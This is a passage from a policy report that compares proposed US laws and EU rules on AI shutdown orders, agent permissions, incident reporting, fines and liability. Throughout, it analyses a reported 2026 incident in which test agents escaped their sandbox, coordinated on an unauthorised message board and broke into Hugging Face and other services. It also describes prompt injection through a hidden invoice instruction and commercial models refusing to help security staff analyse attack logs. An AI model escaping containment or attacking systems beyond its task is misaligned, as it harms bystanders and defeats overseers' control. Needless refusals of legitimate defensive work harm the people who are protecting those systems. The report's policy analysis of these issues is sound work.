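Officials would have to act on uncertain evidence, so they would sometimes stop a safe model. If stopping the model cost Birch and its customers $20 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost them $900 million. In the previous section's example, a catastrophe that killed 10,000 people counted as a $130 billion loss. The suspension would be worth its cost if it had more than about a 0.7% chance of preventing that catastrophe. If it would instead prevent $1 billion in property damage, just enough to count as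 catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, the chance would have to be above 90%.

The bill sets the same condition for both cases, although the second needs far more evidence. A narrower order would reduce the cost of a mistake. If Commerce could prevent the $1 billion loss equally well by disabling the model's hacking tools, at a tenth of the cost, a 9% chance would be enough. Requiring officials to use the least disruptive order likely to work would therefore help. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer by requiring proportionate action. Neither it nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act compensates a company stopped by mistake.

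### Political misuse

A president could use these powers to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a favoured competitor. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it used export controls against the company's models. The timing does not prove that the June action was political, since the models were unusually good at hacking. Rivals would also have good reason to lobby for an order that takes a developer out of the market for 45 days.

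Lieu's office argues that the government needs a clear procedure, pointing out that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. This is a good reply to the suggestion that companies would be safer without a new law, because the government can already stop a model by improvised means. Those means can be less predictable than a power with written reasons, deadlines and notice to Congress.

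The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only way for the president and other agencies to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as trade policy, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real one. Publishing provisional orders would make misuse easier to notice, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order.

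Officials could also misuse the power by refusing to act. A Secretary who wanted to protect a friendly company could ignore a verifier's warning, because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order. Since section 8 would be the only route, no other agency could step in. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to answer every warning in writing within a few days and send a copy to its committees.

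### Orders that come too late

An order can stop a developer from continuing, but it cannot undo a cyberattack or recall an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act is especially exposed to this problem because it allows an order only after an incident. The company would have 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, and officials would then need time to investigate and consult. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only after learning of the danger, for example from a verifier or an incident report.

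Companies might also hesitate to report an early failure if doing so could lead to a shutdown. Officials could encourage reporting by responding to prompt reports with narrow, temporary restrictions where possible, and reserving full shutdowns for dangers that the company hid or could not control.

If a danger developed within minutes, the required off switch would help more than the Secretary's power to order its use, because the developer could act without waiting for an order. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, compared such controls to brakes, which let cars go fast. He expects developers with reliable controls to release products sooner and win customers. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to build good controls, but confidence in them could also encourage companies to take greater risks. CISA could check whether that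 confidence is justified by holding unannounced drills and measuring how long each company takes to stop every running copy of its model.

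## Checks on AI systems connected to the internet and to other software

Limits on what an AI agent can access can prevent harm before the agent misbehaves, whereas an off switch is useful once it has started. For example, an agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it. Several members of Congress called for limits on access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but none of their proposals has become law.

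### How connection changes the risk

An AI agent can do damage without a person acting on its answer, but only if it has the right access. To delete a folder on a server, for example, it needs a network connection, valid credentials (such as a password or digital key), and a tool for deleting files. Removing any one of these would stop it from deleting the wrong folder. Security specialists use the term least privilege for giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

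Small error rates also matter more over a long task. If an average of one in every 1,000 steps an agent takes is harmful, a 200-step task has about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful step. A person who checked every step might catch most of the harmful ones, but companies use agents largely to avoid that work.

Connection also exposes an agent to instructions from strangers. In a prompt injection, somebody hides commands in a web page, email or document for an agent to follow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text. A chatbot that follows the hidden commands gives a bad answer, but an agent might send money or confidential files to the attacker. The danger is greatest when the same agent reads material from strangers and holds valuable credentials, so a company can reduce it by using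 one agent to read the material and another to hold the credentials.

### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, a newsletter article from that month. It had reduced the models' refusals to help with hacking, which is standard practice in tests of a model's maximum ability. The agents ran in a sandbox that let them download software but was supposed to keep them off the open internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them in the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

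METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, adds that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. According to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the agents were on the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services.

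Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before learning that it came from someone else's test. When its security staff tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models refused on safety grounds, so the staff had to run models with published weights on their own computers. Safeguards against hackers can therefore also obstruct defenders, and a law that required strict refusals would need an exception for verified defenders.

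The Anthropic models that hacked three companies were also being tested. A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would have taken effect too late in both cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in under three laws

Of the three American measures considered here, only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, while the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were still bills. A court or regulator could disagree with the interpretation of their wording that follows.

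SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts under that law only if it injures someone, and the break-in compromised only computers and data. The break-in also fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

OpenAI might still have had to report the incident under SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The provision excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but finding a flaw in a sandbox is not obviously deception. Outsiders cannot easily check how OpenAI judged this, because the reports are confidential.

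The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, assuming that at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident, with no condition about injury. The bill does not define the phrase, but on any ordinary meaning, a developer has lost control of agents that leave their test environment and attack another company without approval. Incidents involving unreleased models would also count, because the official reporting form would have to ask whether an incident involved "the internal utilization of a frontier model".

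If the bill's 72-hour period had started on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's public statement, the report would have been due on 24 July. The report might have told officials little beyond what OpenAI had already announced. The duty would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent.

A reporting deadline does not help a developer discover an incident, and in this case the victim, Hugging Face, knew about the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face could have reported it under the bill as a member of the public, but officials would not have had to review the report, and the company did not know whose agents had attacked it. Congress could address this by letting officials ask every frontier developer to check its own records when a company reports an attack by unidentified agents.

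The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply because it covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the break-in may not qualify, because OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation.

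The text from the US House of Representatives supports both sides. It defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place "in a controlled environment". This suggests that other structured testing can happen outside one, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered its agents even after they escaped. The better argument is that the attack was not part of any test. No tester had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be one. The exclusion makes sense because it lets developers provoke bad behaviour without reporting it each time, but that reason does not apply to an attack on a bystander.

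If the exclusion did not apply, the break-in would probably count as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI could reply that it intended the agents to do well in the test and only their method was wrong. But the bill's examples include a system altering "safety restrictions" without authorisation, which is close to what happened.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI for these models. A covered company must make its technology "available to a third party" and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. AI Central identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and an unreleased successor. After METR and Redwood Research had investigated, Common Dreams described an unreleased research model. An unreleased model was not available to customers and had earned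 nothing.

It makes more sense to treat OpenAI as a covered company because of its established products, and then apply the company's duties to all its covered technology, than to make each model pass the revenue test by itself. The bill defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, so an unreleased model would count if that cost exceeded $100 million. If each model had to pass the revenue test, even GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, because it came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. Every new model would be exempt until at least the year after its release, which would defeat the purpose of the bill.

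| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | What decides the result | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Loss of control must cause death or bodily injury | Probably not, unless the escape counts as deception |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | "Loss of control" needs no injury | Almost certainly, within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | The exclusion for structured testing, and whether the revenue test applies to each model | Probably, within 15 days, but both points are open to dispute |

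The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case poorly because its drafters could not have had the case in mind. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. One added sentence would solve the first problem by ending the exclusion for testing when a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

### Containment during tests

The FRONTIER Act as introduced does not require developers to isolate models during tests. A safety framework would have to describe how the company protects unpublished weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer". That would help prevent theft of the model, but a company could protect its weights well and still let an agent attack someone else's server.

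Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said at an event in August 2026 that he would try to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines" to the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He said the bill already assumes a good deal of containment, and he was still asking for advice on how to write the guidelines. Earlier that month, he had joined other lawmakers in a letter asking OpenAI for more information about the break-in.

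A containment rule would have to account for agents' frequent need for outside software, which is why OpenAI's sandbox included a route for downloading it. Testers can instead copy the necessary software into the sandbox beforehand and then disconnect the sandbox, but this takes time and makes some tests less realistic. A company that did this alone would move more slowly than its rivals, which is a good reason to impose the same requirement on all of them.

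Perfect isolation would be an unrealistic standard. When OpenAI attacked its own research systems before resuming training in October, its agents escaped from their sandboxes again. A more practical rule would require developers to try to break their own sandbox before each dangerous test, put a second barrier behind it, and have someone monitor the test who can stop it. The rule could apply only to models above a certain level of hacking ability, since most tests do not need these precautions.

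Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act comes closer to a containment requirement. It would mandate secure testing of advanced models before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Its effect on containment would depend on what counted as secure testing.

### Rules based on an agent's powers

The article in Common Dreams argues that Congress should regulate what agents are allowed to do, not only how intelligent they are. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that could run code, change infrastructure or spend money would need limited credentials, strict logging, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to shut it down.

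This approach would cover a risk that the compute threshold misses. An agent's powers are also easier to check than its intelligence. For example, an official can find out whether an agent has a database password much more easily than whether it surpasses human thinking.

But an agent can gain powers that the company did not give it. OpenAI's test agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, so a rule based on their permissions might have classed them as low-risk. Regulators would therefore also need to consider what a model could do if it broke its limits. A strict sandbox makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, even if its task is harmless.

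An AI agent's permissions also change often. A business might connect an agent to a calendar on Monday and to its payment system on Friday, and no regulator could approve every change. It would be more practical for the law to set clear duties for whoever grants the access, and for officials to check a sample of companies or investigate after an incident.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, to publish standards and best practices for organisations that have AI agents in their networks, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026)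 lists what they would help organisations to do:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems;
- verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the seller's word;
- watch agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

The standards would be guidance for most businesses, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The safeguards could spread well beyond government, because a software company that adds good controls for federal customers has little reason to remove them for other customers.

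An inventory of AI agents is a sensible first step. Employees can switch on agents themselves, and suppliers can embed them in other software, so a security team may not know an agent exists until it causes trouble. Crowell & Moring add that the standards would call for several levels of security, so that one failure would not expose the whole system.

The bill would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. An inventory lists the agents a company has found on its own systems, but the attackers came from outside using other people's logins, so they might have looked like ordinary users at first. Continuous monitoring at OpenAI could have revealed the unauthorised message board sooner, but the bill would bind OpenAI only as a federal contractor, and it might not treat agents under test as deployed.

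Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy sells internet domain names, and Infoblox sells tools for managing the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting DNS-based ways of finding AI agents. The companies may still be right about what is needed, and open standards that any supplier can use would make it harder for one company to dominate.

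### Reporting safeguard failures

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed broader reporting duties in a policy framework, not a bill. Developers would have to report material safety and security incidents promptly. According to Crowell & Moring, these would include loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement.

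Including safeguard failures would improve on the state laws. If an agent escaped from a sandbox and staff stopped it before it did any harm, officials could still learn that this type of sandbox had a weakness. Under Cantwell's approach, a developer might also have to report that a new model was unusually good at hacking, even before it had attacked anyone. A bill would need to define "material" and "promptly", or each company would apply its own definition.

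Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act is a voluntary alternative that would help people report and track flaws in AI systems. Researchers and small companies may be more open in a voluntary system, since a report does not amount to admitting a violation. But the companies with the worst records have the most reason not to take part, so a voluntary system would work better alongside a compulsory one for serious incidents.

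The Common Dreams article recommends that reports contain enough technical evidence for independent investigators to reconstruct what a system did, which permissions it had and which safeguards failed. Ian Reynolds, who works on public policy at Hugging Face, also called for standardised disclosure, according to Defense One. If officials passed such information on, other developers could use it to look for the same weakness in their own systems.

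### Identity, consent and records in the AI AGENT Act

Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. It would let people choose their own agent to shop, post or manage settings on online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair terms. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), also contains the most detailed American proposal on what an agent may do for its user. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

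Suppose a woman wants an agent to book hotels on a large travel site. Under the draft, the company behind the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. She would then authorise the agent for a limited purpose, and the site would need a way to verify that the request came from her. The agent could have no more access to the site than she has. It would have to keep real-time records of what it did for her and show them to her on request. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. She could withdraw her consent at any time through a simple method that the FTC would have to establish.

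The agent would also have to act with ordinary care and avoid foreseeable harm to its user, and it could not use her data for advertising. She could not waive these protections, even by accepting terms of service. A company whose agents repeatedly broke the rules could lose its registration.

These rules have gaps as security measures. The FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent might operate for that long before anybody checked it. Users could have records deleted, which is good for privacy but could remove evidence of an attack. The draft would expressly allow a platform to block an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". To block an agent after a first offence, the platform would have to rely on its own security standards, report the refusal to the FTC and give the agent's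 company time to fix the problem. It could keep the agent out in the meantime.

The bill could also increase some of the risks it tries to control. Opening a new interface on every large platform would give attackers more places to try, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open how much compulsory access would add to this risk. The bill also does not address agents that operate a person's web browser and appear to the platform as that person. A company that found the official route too strict could build such an agent instead.

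The bill also does not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs far more than expected. The user, hotel, platform and agent provider could each argue that someone else should bear the loss.

Some of the technology that Senator Warner's draft bill depends on is not ready. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the bill's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, were not yet in place. The bill would ask NIST to find or write standards for permissions that are limited and revocable, proof of an agent's identity, and records that others can audit. Those standards would be useful even if Congress never required platforms to give agents access, because banks and hospitals need the same functions for their own agents.

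### The European rules

The European Union regulates connected software more directly through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024. It applies to software and hardware products that connect to other devices or networks, whether or not they use AI. Makers must protect their products against unauthorised access, record security-related activity and supply security updates. Most of these duties begin in December 2027. Makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 2026, so this duty was not yet in force when the Hugging Face break-in happened two months earlier.

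An agent that a customer installs on a laptop would normally be a product under this law. One that runs entirely as an online service might not be, though other EU security rules could cover it. The law is also better suited to software flaws than to an agent's bad decisions. If an agent with a valid password deletes the wrong database, its software may have worked as designed.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It places duties on developers of the most powerful models and also sets rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Its rules for sensitive areas do not yet apply, but they will require activity logs and effective human oversight. They would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that orders office supplies.

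### Five basic checks

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets specific rules on the five checks in this table, but both would hold a large developer to any promise it makes about them in its safety framework. The three American measures in the table are bills.

| Check | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | AI AGENT Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation during tests | Silent | Silent | Silent | No specific rule |
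| Least access | Silent | Required for federal agencies and contractors; guidance for others | Required, within the limits that the user sets | Access controls required in connected products from 2027 |
| Logging | Existing records must be kept after a government order | Monitoring required for federal agencies and contractors; guidance for others | Required | Required in connected products from 2027, and later in sensitive AI systems |
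| Human approval | Silent | Guidance on controls that let people allow or deny actions | Required to authorise an agent or transfer its authority, but not for each action | Oversight required in sensitive AI systems, but not yet |
| Ability to revoke access | Required, for customers' access to the model | Required for federal agencies and contractors; guidance for others | Required | Ability to stop the system required in sensitive AI systems, but not yet |

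The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to be able to cut customers off from their models, and the AI AGENT Act requires that users be able to cut an agent off from an online account. A business needs both safeguards, because stopping a model does not cancel passwords that an agent has already copied.

Human approval is the most expensive check and the one American lawmakers have developed least. If a company had 50 agents that each took 400 actions a day, and a person needed 30 seconds to judge each action, the company would need 21 people working eight-hour days to approve them all. If only 1% of the actions needed approval, one person could do it in 100 minutes. A rule would therefore have to identify the actions that matter, such as large payments, deletions, new software and messages to outsiders. Even then, a person who has approved many harmless requests may stop looking closely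 at new ones.

Logs cost much less, but they help only if somebody reads them or a program raises an alarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, far too many for a person to read in real time. An attacker or an agent could also alter the logs, so a company should keep a copy that its agents cannot reach.

### Developers, builders and business users

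Three companies often share responsibility for one agent. Suppose Birch, the invented frontier developer from earlier sections, sells access to its model. Dogwood, a start-up, uses the model to build an agent that pays invoices. Elm, a hotel chain, buys the agent and connects it to its bank account. Elm then receives a fraudulent invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the agent pays $400,000 to a thief.

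None of the state frontier laws would require anyone to report this incident. The loss is far below $1 billion, nobody was hurt, and Dogwood and Elm are not frontier developers. Birch might have to report it under the FRONTIER Act if obeying a stranger's instructions counted as loss of control. The bill is unclear on this point, and reporting every successful prompt injection would overwhelm officials with minor cases. The AI AGENT Act would not apply unless the agent was acting for Elm on a large online platform. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give Elm useful guidance, but Elm would not have to follow it unless it was a federal contractor. General laws on fraud, banking and contracts would govern most of what happened next.

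The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the maker of a model, the provider of a finished system and the business that uses it. American lawmakers could do the same for agents with dangerous powers. The model's maker is best placed to isolate its tests and make the model resist hidden instructions. The provider can give the agent narrow permissions by default, record its actions and include a reliable way to disconnect it. Only the business using the agent can decide which accounts it may use and who must approve its payments.

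Until a law assigns these duties, businesses have to assign them by contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to list all their agents and each one's credentials and network access, and to require suppliers to address security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. It also recommends giving agents only the access they need, maintaining meaningful human oversight and having an emergency plan that covers agents. A large hotel chain could probably get such terms from a start-up, but a single hotel buying from a large technology company would usually have to accept the standard contract. The hotel could still set its bank account to block payments to new recipients until a manager approves them.

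## Fines, lawsuits and whether they deter

California can fine a large frontier developer at most $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

The table compares maximum penalties with a day's revenue at that reported rate. The FRONTIER Act amounts come from the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* by Rep. Trahan's office, and the AI Kill Switch Act amounts come from Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*.

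| Law | Status on 4 December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it | Share of a day's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 0.6% |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 0.6%, then 1.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties | Introduced | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | 0.6% |
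| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Introduced | $10 million per violation per day | Federal government | 5.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, duty to have an off switch | Introduced | $2 million per day | Department of Homeland Security | 1.1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders | Introduced | $20 million per day | Department of Homeland Security | 11% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | About 11 days' revenue |

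Illinois's SB 315 also allows civil penalties against large frontier developers. New York's legislature first approved maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the governor negotiated down.

The European maximum is much larger. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, 3% is almost $2 billion, and the amount grows with the company. The American amounts are fixed, so they shrink relative to the industry's revenue as it rises. Small fines are still more than the White House Accord offers. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed its "morally binding" promises because a company could stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

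### When breaking a promise pays

A fine's deterrent effect depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. In the two-company example, a penalty restored safety only when its expected cost exceeded what a company gained by cutting safeguards.

Suppose a developer earning $178 million a day promises eight weeks of testing, stops after six, and releases a model that adds 5% to its revenue. The two extra weeks of sales bring in about $125 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 for one broken promise is $1 million, so the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. For the fines to exceed that gain, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had committed more than 125 separate violations.

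A daily fine can deter better, but only if the violation lasts. If a court held that the developer was in breach until it completed the missing tests, and the developer took 200 days to complete them, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would be $200 million. The expected penalty would then exceed the gain if the chance of detection and punishment was above about 63%. If the court counted only the two missing weeks, the maximum would be $14 million, which is less than the gain even if detection and punishment were certain. The Under Secretary could settle this in advance by defining when a skipped test stops being a violation.

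Yearly compliance audits matter a great deal for deterrence, because without them detection would depend on an employee coming forward or on the company's own published reports. Increasing the chance of detection from 10% to 80% raises the expected penalty as much as multiplying the fine by eight, and is easier to defend in court than an enormous fine for a small offence.

Breach of a shutdown order is much easier to detect, since officials can check whether the model is still on sale, but the fines may be too small to deter it. If the forbidden model brings in more than 5.6% of the company's revenue, selling it earns more than the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day. For the AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day, the threshold is 11%. A flagship model could easily exceed both thresholds.

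Companies rarely defy a government order so openly, partly because fines are not the only consequence. Wilful violations of an emergency order would be a crime under the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would go further and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Personal liability is a stronger deterrent for a rich company because shareholders pay for a fine, while executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. It is also harsher on an engineer who made a mistake, so the exact wording of "wilful" would matter.

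### Lawsuits and inquiries under older laws

Two lawsuits filed against OpenAI after the agent incidents do not depend on any frontier AI statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that developers cannot escape responsibility "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'", according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. OpenAI is contesting the suit and says it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

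Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, from advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida. The first request goes further than the state frontier laws, none of which requires outside approval before development. If the court granted it, the order would bind OpenAI but leave its rivals free to continue, a problem that a general rule is supposed to avoid.

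The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also begun an inquiry into the industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as exaggerating how safe a product is. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An inquiry gives the agency access to documents that the public cannot see, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

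### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

A person or company harmed by an AI system can also sue for damages. The rules differ mainly in what the victim must prove.

To prove negligence, or carelessness, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion in Congress. Elm, the invented hotel chain whose agent paid $400,000 to a thief, could argue that the agent's maker should have tested it against hidden instructions. But American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money, so Elm would probably have to rely on its contract. That may not help either, because one large AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according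 to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Product liability applies when somebody sells a defective product or fails to warn about its dangers. The main obstacle to applying it to AI has been whether software counts as a product. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that American courts have typically treated software sold on its own as a service. This may be changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, which makes an AI chatbot, but the ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

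Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the law gives it no reason to consider whether releasing a model was worth the remaining danger. Strict liability makes the company pay for those accidents too, so a developer racing its competitors has a reason to slow down as well as to take precautions.

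The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes strict liability for frontier developers in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would apply only to catastrophes, defined as more than $1 billion in property damage, at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the frontier statutes, it would add up harm over 12 months, so many small accidents with the same cause could together qualify. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its descendants for five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt.

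### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would classify AI systems as products. It has no compute threshold, so it would cover a small company's chatbot as well as a frontier model.

Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant would have to show that one of these was more likely than not to be true, and that it caused the harm:

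- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not do what the developer had expressly promised.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

Liability on the last ground would be strict. The first ground would normally require the claimant to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, which is hard for someone who has never seen how the company trains its models. The bill would ease that burden by dropping the requirement if the design was manifestly unreasonable, and by letting a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

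A system that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective for the risk the statute addressed, but obeying the statute would not be a complete defence. If courts treated frontier AI laws as such statutes, a company that broke one could owe damages far above the $1 million fine.

The bill lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue. It does not list companies, even though it defines a claimant as "any person", which includes corporations, and one of its headings refers to harm to businesses. Elm and Hugging Face might therefore have no right to sue on their own. Hugging Face would also have difficulty because claims about design and defects depend on the system's condition when it was sold or distributed, and the break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had never sold. The bill is better suited to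 harmful chatbots, which its sponsors had in mind.

A business that uses an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or out of reach of American courts. That would give businesses a good reason to buy from developers able to pay damages. Contracts could not take away a victim's rights, so a clause like the one in the provider's terms might be unenforceable.

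The act would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises concerns about whether this is fair. Applying the act to earlier harm would also not deter it, since companies cannot change what they have already done. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would create similar claims for negligence, strict liability and broken promises, according to the same firm in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

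### Two proposals on hacking by agents

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But it generally covers only intentional access, and a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. According to Dickinson Wright, the new lawsuits and bills are meant to close this gap.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court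 to stop the conduct.

The developer's test would suit the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly claim not to know about it. The dispute would be over whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable. OpenAI could point out it had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and a prosecutor could reply that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Common standards for containment would make such a case easier to decide and help careful companies know when they had done enough.

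Speakers at the discussion Keith reported warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. "Reason to know" is a low standard for a criminal conviction and would suit damages better, with prison reserved for people who knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring describe both the draft and the Hawley and Murphy bill as ways to hold operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents. Third parties need this help more than customers do because they have no contract with the developer and never chose to take the risk.

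Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies facing liability would give "a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That prediction is reasonable for break-ins and lost money, which happen often enough for companies to learn from, but less convincing for catastrophes.

### Harm that courts cannot put right

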